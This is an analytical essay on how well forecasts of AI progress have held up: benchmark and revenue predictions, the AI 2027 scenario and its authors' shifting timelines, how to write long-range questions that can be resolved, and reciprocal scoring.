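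More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83. If he hasn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.008, too close to show much about which group was right.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

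People who expected fast progress forecast AI benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, forecast developments to the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
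| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

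The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than the twentyfold rise in the score suggests. OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% by the time the organisers updated the figures they showed to respondents, so many people had to foresee only the remaining 16 points. On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to hold back high scores because a good hacking result would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts reflected guesses about what companies would publish as well as about AI.

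The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. It actually grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling from the correct starting point, to $19.2 billion, would have been too low.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median was 60% for a higher rating on cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

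Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for the year as those who expected them later. As in the tournament, these forecasts didn't show whose long-range view was better.

### The expert panel and the Millennium Prize problems

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel is larger and more expert. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first answers from 339 scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts forecast a score of 90% or more.

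AI reached 94% in September 2026. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compared this and other outcomes with 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The table compares some of these forecasts with what happened.

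| Quantity | Whose forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
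| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | Median expert on the panel | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

On 8 May, three days before the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems as the most important open questions in the field, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another by 2027, 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%, a quarter gave more than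 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. A short news report by Bazir puts the panel's figure for 2030 at 20%.

Others expected an even longer wait. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd estimated a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that proof after computer checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

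Questions with slightly different wording had drawn very different answers. Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI "operating independently" would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035. A human mathematician worked with Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it fits the panel's wording better than this question's. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), another Metaculus question, asked whether AI or people would solve one first, and 230 forecasters put 38% on AI. The question named no year, so forecasters could judge whether AI or people would move faster without predicting how fast mathematics would move.

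### Errors in the same direction

The misses in Todd's table all underestimated AI progress. Todd traces several of them to one judgment made in early 2025, when progress had sped up and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd also read benchmark scores too literally at first. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores can be closer to high ones than they look.

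If one wrong assumption causes many misses, they provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose a forecaster answers n questions and the errors on any two have a correlation of r. The average error is then as uncertain as it would be with only this many independent questions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Questions asked | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
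| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the correlation r between questions is 0.3, going from 20 questions to 100 barely raises the effective number of independent questions, which can never exceed 1/r. Nobody has measured r for AI questions, but it is unlikely to be small, because one better training method can raise scores in programming, mathematics and computer use together.

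The tournament's four AI questions show how much it matters whether outcomes are independent. If one person had given the superforecasters' probabilities and the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, and that person would look like a hopeless forecaster. But if all four depended on the general speed of AI progress, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely outcome. At about 1 in 43, the forecasts would be a bad miss, but one that a sensible person could make. The same calculations for the domain experts give 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

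The forecasters understood what the questions meant but misjudged the pace of progress. A wider range for that pace, carried through to every answer, would have helped on all the questions at once. Stricter benchmark definitions would not have helped, and neither would more exact answers. Rounding the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gold to 2% would have changed their Brier score by 0.006, while the experts' 8.6% scored 0.12 better. For FrontierMath, a forecast of 32% is off by 62 points and a forecast of 31.6% is off by 62.4. Learning from the error did help, as Todd's forecasts became more accurate once the two mistakes were corrected at the end of 2025.

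Some forecasts were accurate, and others overestimated how quickly things would change. Most forecasters rightly expected AI to have little effect on national output and employment by now, but public concern about technology rose less than Epoch AI's respondents expected. Todd thinks a median forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. AI company leaders' predictions were slightly too early, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. ryan_greenblatt thought there were fairly strong reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, perhaps with AI completing eight-hour tasks at a 50% success rate by August, but that didn't happen.

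Adding a few percentage points to every AI forecast to correct for past caution assumes in every case that progress will be fast. If a chip shortage or a government order slowed AI development, the corrected forecasts would all be wrong together.

### What joining details does to a probability

Readers may take a detailed scenario as a forecast that every part of it will happen. If ten details are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 11%. Some details in published scenarios are far less likely than 80%. Eli Lifland, a superforecaster and one of the writers of the scenario *AI 2027*, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had to choose specific goals for its fictional AI, and he recalled giving that choice perhaps 10% or 20%. Adding an independent detail with a 15% chance to the ten above lowers the chance that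 all of them are true from 11% to 1.6%.

The probability of a detailed scenario depends on how its details are correlated as well as on how likely each one is. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of ten details has a 95% chance if it is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each detail then has an 80% chance overall. If the details are independent once the speed of progress is known, the chance that all ten hold is the average of 0.95^10 and 0.65^10, or 31%. It would be 11% if the details were completely independent, and 80% if they always held or failed together. Details can also conflict, and in the worst case ten details with an 80% chance each could never all be true at once.

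In each of these cases, a well-calibrated writer who includes ten claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, should expect eight of them to be correct. A scenario with several errors may therefore still be the work of a good forecaster.

Readers tend to mistakenly find a longer story more believable. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment with professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, since it includes it, but the second group's estimates were more than three times as high on average. The invasion gives people a reason for the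 break in relations, and they judge how well the events fit together instead of considering how each could fail to happen. For the same reason, the theft of an AI company's model followed by a US takeover of the leading laboratories may well seem likelier than the takeover alone.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo published the essay *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades every claim for 2022 to 2024 that could reasonably count as a prediction. The grading took about an hour.

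| Year described | Claims | Fully right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% to 50% and then 44%, as expected at longer horizons. But the samples are small. Even if claims about 2022 and 2024 had been equally likely to succeed, a gap at least this large in favour of 2022 would appear about one time in nine. One person graded the claims, mostly by intuition. Kokotajlo also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check the essay's calibration.

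Still, 19 of the essay's 35 claims were fully right, in a field that changed as much as any in those years. If each claim had independently had a 54% chance of being right, the probability that all 35 were right would have been about one in two billion. Nobody should have relied on the essay being right in every detail, but a reader in 2021 who expected the general direction it described would have been better prepared than most.

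The grader thought the claims about technology were more accurate than those about society. Kokotajlo had predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations, and a commenter noted that xAI used about 3 × 10^25 for a model that year. The claims that seemed furthest off were that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Few factories that could make AI chips opened between 2022 and 2024, and none of them could make the most advanced kind.

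In an interview with the magazine Asterisk (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*), Kokotajlo said that reality had stayed closer to the essay's story than expected, partly because he was lucky with the exact years. The essay had AI agents with their own computers arriving in 2025 and useful assistants in 2026. It placed the US–China fight over chips in 2024, two years late. Kokotajlo also expected several hundred million people to be talking to chatbots in 2026, which was too few.

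Several of the errors came from details added to a correct claim, that capable agents would arrive by 2025. Kokotajlo expected companies to build them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but the companies used mathematics, programming and web research instead. Kokotajlo also expected assistants to play video games with their users, and later attributed this error to not having worked out the cost of processing the many images a model needs to follow a game.

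Kokotajlo's largest error was about politics. He predicted that by 2026 AI would produce mass propaganda and the internet would split into separate systems for rival ideological groups. Little of this has visibly happened, though he remains unsure how much hidden influence there has been.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues made the scenario as concrete and numerical as they could, which lets others check it.

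*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, compared 15 of the scenario's numerical predictions with events and calculated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario on each. Overall, reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario was taking about eighteen months. The paper judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

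| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%.

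Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The scenario's central measure is how much AI speeds up AI research, which by the authors' own estimate had reached only 17% of the predicted gain. Part of the shortfall came from a mistaken starting point, as they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. One of them replied that company revenue had by then exceeded the scenario's forecast. Todd's figures support this, with Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario at that date.

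The gap in research speed then closed within months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the overall pace at 70% to 90% by August. In November, after METR's review of Anthropic, they estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. Research speed had been the scenario's weakest point in February but was one of its most impressive by November, although METR's own range for the total acceleration was wide.

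The survey analysed by Epoch AI and the scenario *AI 2027* made forecasts on two of the same subjects. Both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, with the survey forecasting 88% for the end of 2025 and *AI 2027* forecasting 85% for the middle of that year. *AI 2027* was much closer on revenue. Its forecast was 10% too low for one company, while the survey's median was 47% too low for three. *AI 2027* had the advantage of being published in April 2025, several months after the survey opened. Still, combining many claims into a scenario doesn't seem to have made the individual claims less accurate, though it does make it less likely that all of them are right.

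### How the authors' dates moved

The *AI 2027* team keeps a record of its members' median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. The dates below come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and, for April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
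|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

During 2025 the forecast dates moved later, partly because progress was slower than in the scenario and partly because the forecasters corrected their model. Early in 2026, new AI systems did better than the forecasters expected. Kokotajlo had thought that AI would need to complete tasks that take people about three years, with 80% success, before a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered that to one year. This change and a new estimate of how quickly task length doubles were enough to move the date for such an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028.

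The largest change came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In November, the group also gave chances of between 35% and 65% that AI would match top experts across all cognitive work before 2028. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's review, from which they inferred an acceleration that the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance.

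Outcomes with a stated chance below 4% sometimes happen, so one such miss doesn't prove that a model was overconfident. But the forecasting methods still disagreed after the update. Keeping only the model runs that matched METR's findings gave a median date of February 2027, while extending recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The methods share much of their data, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than this range of about a year and a half.

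Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new. They shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change, though, since a forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's date moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in sixteen. That is weak evidence of a shared error like Todd's, and the later reversals during 2025 count against a steady bias.

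Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later in nine months, then a year and a half earlier in three, while the event was only three to five years away. A date such as "December 2030" therefore names a month even though the next quarterly revision may move it by more than a year. The month is harmless in the forecasters' own records, where it shows how the forecast moves, but a reader planning around it should allow for a range of several years.

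### What scenarios are for

Kokotajlo defends scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting, though he accepted in the interview with Collier that a complete story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims. But a writer who tries to describe a future step by step may discover that the steps don't fit together, or that an outcome that sounded absurd follows from ordinary decisions. A written story also helps people who disagree about abstractions such as "fast takeoff", because each can point to the paragraph where their expectations diverge.

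Writing a scenario can raise new questions. While working on the 2021 essay, Kokotajlo had to decide what chatbots would say when users asked whether they had feelings, and who would influence the answers. Few people were discussing this then, but companies now publish documents about it. A list of forecasting questions would not have included the subject until someone had imagined a world with hundreds of millions of chatbot users.

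Tversky and Kahneman's experiment gives reason to be cautious about one of these benefits. Kokotajlo describes changing one's mind when each step of a story makes sense. The forecasters who considered an invasion of Poland had much the same experience, and they gave the more detailed scenario a higher probability when it should have been lower. A writer can guard against this by estimating the probability of the outcome before filling in the story, then estimating the probability of each step given the earlier ones and multiplying. If the story makes the outcome seem likelier, the writer should be able to name a route to it that the first estimate overlooked.

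The defence also fits some scenarios better than others. Kokotajlo offered the 2021 essay as a best guess at one plausible course of events. *AI 2027* describes its story as "one of many possible futures", but also states that it aims for predictive accuracy. Critics can fairly check such a scenario against events, as its authors have done themselves. The authors can fairly ask critics to judge each claim separately and not to require every one to be right.

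Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction for that year. Its authors complain that newspapers described them as confident about 2027, then reported a retreat by comparing the most likely year they gave in 2025 with the median dates they gave later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot, even within one forecast. Suppose someone gives an event an 8% chance in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, with the rest spread over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that the event has happened by the end of that year is only 26%, and it doesn't pass 50% until 2029. This person could honestly write a scenario in which the event happens in 2027 while thinking it probably won't happen by then.

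*Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would move more slowly. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, *AI 2027* added a clarification to its front page that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year and that their medians were later.

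## Writing questions that can still be settled years later

Outside readers could check *AI 2027* because it gave numbers and dates for much of what it predicted, and less than two years had passed. Over longer periods, exact numbers can become hard to check because the benchmarks, companies and data sources behind them change or disappear. Vague wording doesn't solve this, since it left many of the old forecasts in Muehlhauser's review impossible to judge.

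In a forecast about 2040, anyone could settle "Will an AI score at least 90% on FrontierMath?" from a published score, but AI has already passed that mark, so the question no longer helps anyone plan. "Will AI do most of the work of research mathematicians?" will probably still matter in 2040, but someone will have to decide what counts as most of the work, so forecasters who answer it now also have to guess how strict that person will be.

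### How exact criteria age

Metaculus has two questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and both define it by a list of tests that a single system must pass. Anthony (2020) opened the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. Its tests include a Turing test, in which judges talk with machines and people and try to tell them apart. The system must also match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

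The harder question adds a physical task. According to the copy of the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions. It must also score at least 90% on a large set of exam questions and pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio.

Because a system must pass every test, the last one it passes sets the date. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said that leading models had already met several of the easier question's benchmarks (Blockchain News, 2026), but the question stayed open. Passing the remaining tests may depend as much on whether anyone runs them as on what AI can do. A company that sells office software gains little from teaching the same system to play a 1980s video game or build a toy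 car. A judge in a Turing test can also identify a very capable chatbot by asking for something its makers have trained it to refuse. An AI could therefore do most of the world's office work and still not count as general under these rules.

The table shows forecasters' median dates. The 2022 dates come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, and the last date comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

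| When forecasters gave the date | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Late 2026 | not available | April 2030 |

The date for the harder question moved about ten years earlier, while the date for the easier one moved by little more than a year at most, even though AI improved enormously in that period. Forecasters may have judged the easier tests well in 2022. But the date may also have barely moved because it now depends on when someone will organise a proper Turing test, in which case it contains little information about AI.

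Even these lists leave some decisions to a judge. Metaculus's administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed. The easier question originally referred to the standard of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, and the administrators had to work out from old transcripts how demanding that standard was.

A question's data source can also be revised, or can miss part of what the question is meant to measure. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and showed respondents a starting level of 2% taken from an economics paper. A later version of the paper gave estimates with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% was a ninefold rise from the original starting level, but a little over fourfold from the revised one. Another of the panel's questions uses Our World in Data's figure for global private AI investment.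 That makes the question easy to settle, but the figure leaves out companies' internal research, government funding and data centre construction, so it could largely miss a boom in AI investment.

Question writers can easily prevent some of these problems by naming the version of a benchmark or dataset, saying what will replace it if the publisher stops updating it, and stating whether later revisions count. METR had moved to a new, harder set of tasks by November 2026, so anyone writing a question about task length in 2028 needs to specify which tasks they mean. A fallback clause doesn't help if the measure still exists but no longer matters.

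### Four ways to settle a broad question

If no exact measure will last, the question needs some other way to reach an answer.

| Method | What it measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One named judge | When that person will publicly agree | The judge dies, stays silent or changes definition |
| Future vote of a panel | Whether most members will agree | Membership changes, or members read the question differently |
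| Standing council | Whether an institution will find that its criteria are met | It loses funding, acts late or comes under pressure |
| Several measures combined | Progress on the chosen measures | The measures age together or all miss the same ability |

The 2022 tournament used a named judge when it asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that he would by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. A human judge can weigh developments nobody foresaw. But Bostrom, born in 1973, would be 127 in 2100, so a question with that horizon needs a successor or a rule for choosing one.

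Forecasters also have to predict what the judge means by the term. Other questions put to the same group suggest how much this matters. A straight line between the superforecasters' 2050 and 2100 answers gives about a 42% chance of Bostrom's affirmation by 2070 and even odds around 2077. Asked when one system would pass a list of tests much like Metaculus's, they gave a median date of 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they put only a 13% chance on AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or cause a comparably profound transformation. The comparison is rough, since around 30 superforecasters answered the question about Bostrom and 78 answered the survey. Still, readers would get very different pictures depending on which of these figures they saw described as a forecast of "AGI".

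Discussion didn't bring the tournament's AI experts to a shared view of the judge, either. As forecasters exchanged arguments over several months, the spread of superforecasters' estimates on the Bostrom question shrank by 42%, while the spread of AI experts' estimates tripled. Only five AI experts answered, so one or two of them changing their minds could explain the increase.

Recession is another broad concept, and in the United States a standing committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when each one began and ended, using several measures and no fixed formula. The committee announced in December 2008 that a recession had started in December 2007, but a one-year delay hardly matters for a question with a 20-year horizon. A similar committee for AI would need funding for decades and a procedure for replacing members. If laws or contracts depended on its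 decisions, AI companies would have a strong reason to lobby it.

Combining several measures avoids the need for a judge, but the rule for combining them strongly affects whether the question can be settled. Suppose a question uses five benchmarks, and each independently has a 15% chance of becoming unusable before the deadline. If the question needs all five, the chance that it can be settled as written is only 44% (0.85^5). If any three are enough, the chance is 97%. The benefit shrinks if the benchmarks tend to fail together, which is likely if all five test written answers, because the same advance would push every score to the maximum.

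### The panel's question about AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's question to its expert panel about AGI combines a detailed definition with a future vote by the panelists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, within the cost limit given earlier. In 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date for that agreement, if it happens by then, was 2050.

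The definition compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025. Without that date, the standard would rise each year as workers used AI to get better at their jobs. But someone voting in 2050 would need to know how well a leading accountant worked in 2025, so researchers would have to record it now.

The vote may relax the strictest part of the definition, the word "every". If there were 200 such occupations, and AI independently had a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each, it would have only a 13% chance of meeting it in all of them. A list of tests would require AI to meet the standard in every occupation, but a panel would probably overlook one or two where it fell short, though forecasters can only guess how many.

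A definition can shift even within one document. The main text of the Institute's announcement uses the definition above, but a footnote describes AGI as a system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than beating nine in ten professionals, but the footnote leaves out cost and the reference to every occupation. If forecasters answered one version and panelists in 2040 voted on the other, the vote wouldn't settle the question the forecasters had answered.

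Who is on the panel also matters. Of the original 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, 264 answered both the first survey and the eighth, nine months later. The Institute plans to run the surveys through 2028, but the median expert's date for the vote, if there is one, is 2050. Someone would have to keep the panel going until then and choose new members. A panel that recruits mainly people who work with AI might recognise AGI years before one that recruits mainly economists.

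### A share of votes is not a probability

The panel's first survey, in summer 2025, included a question that was much harder to interpret. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. In the first version of the report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

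In an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal showed that the same belief can produce quite different answers depending on how people interpret the question. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid, and a 10% chance that the panel will misjudge it, whether or not it is rapid. The chance that the panel will mostly choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1, or 28%. If 80% of panelists choose "rapid" when the panel leans that way, and 10% do when it doesn't, the expected share of votes for "rapid" is 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.1, or about 30%.

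| What the forecaster reports | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 23% |
| Chance that the panel mostly chooses "rapid" | 28% |
| Share choosing "rapid", if squared error decides the score | 30% |
| Share choosing "rapid", if absolute error decides the score | 10% |

Under squared error, the best answer is the average share, 0.28 × 80% + 0.72 × 10%, or about 30%. Under absolute error, it is the median share, which is 10% because the panel most likely won't lean towards "rapid". According to titotal, the Institute uses squared error, so a forecaster with this view of the panel who answered 23% would believe there was only about an 11% chance of rapid progress.

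A share and a probability match in the special case where nearly all voters will agree. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 30% chance minimizes their expected squared error by answering 30%, although that answer is certain to be wrong. When voters can disagree, as they will about AI progress, the two numbers no longer match.

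It isn't clear which question the panelists thought they were answering. The description of the scenarios ran to about three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster on the panel later said they had misread it. Rewording the report can't recover what the other panelists meant by their answers.

By early December 2025 the Institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of its authors, argued that predicting the panel's view is useful because researchers can score the prediction and because it separates a stubborn member's own opinion from what that member expects everyone else to conclude. Karger also said that the error did not much affect the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the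 other findings stood but disagreed that one question could separate the two opinions. A person who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance of happening or that the panel will vote almost at random.

titotal suggested asking for the person's own probability first, then for the chance that the panel will mostly choose each scenario, and finally for the share that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. The 2026 question about AGI is an improvement because it asks for the chance of a majority, which is a genuine probability. It still doesn't ask whether panelists expect the majority to be right.

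A vote also depends on people agreeing about what AI can already do. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Yarrow Bouchard, who first criticised the question, guessed in late 2025 that progress of this kind by 2030 had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. One of the report's authors said that some people thought it had already happened. By 2030, software may have gone past the rapid scenario while household robots fall short of the slow one, and panelists would have to decide which matters more.

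### Scoring distant questions now

Forecasters who answer a question about 2100 will probably never receive a score, so they have little incentive to work carefully. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The organisers divide people with strong records into two separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and a smaller squared error wins a larger prize. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to match its forecast is to do the same.

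The incentive can fail if, for example, three forecasters all guess that pandemics will kill nobody in the next century, because their answers match perfectly and they collect the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that one member whom the others know to be diligent is enough to prevent this, as long as everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. People may also ignore useful information that they think the other group lacks. Large groups reduce this problem, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

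Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win money, and another that the money would go to those whose forecasts came closest to a superforecaster panel's. They told a control group that winners would be drawn at random. The scores below compare typical errors with the control group's average, and lower is better.

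| Group | Median forecast only | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on reciprocal accuracy | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on actual accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for people's middle estimates and slightly worse for their whole ranges. But the superforecasters whose estimates people tried to match were competing on actual accuracy, over less than a month. For a question about 2100, the outcome would come too late to reward either group for accuracy, so the experiment is weaker evidence about distant questions than the close scores suggest. In a second study, two teams of skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams converged, but nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that were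 never tried.

A deeper objection is that the two groups can share an error. Karger and colleagues justify the method with a model in which each forecaster's information is centred on the truth. Suppose instead that everyone's estimate tends to be 20 points too low, with individual errors of about 10 points around that. The averages of two groups of 25 would typically differ by only about 3 points, so both groups would earn excellent scores for forecasts that were about 20 points off.

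The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for AI reaching Olympiad gold by July 2025 shows the risk of this, because AI reached that level in time. Under reciprocal scoring against the superforecasters, a forecaster who believed the chance was 50% would have done best to report 2.3%. The honest forecast would have received a better Brier score under ordinary scoring (0.25) than the superforecasters' figure (0.95).

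Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records shouldn't expect their peers to be biased, since superforecasters were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. But that record comes mostly from short-range questions about world events, and superforecasters' misses on AI were large and in the same direction. One way to reduce the problem is to collect each person's own forecast separately from their prediction of the other group's forecast. If many forecasters privately disagree with the figure they expect from their peers, the gap is a warning that averaging shouldn't hide.

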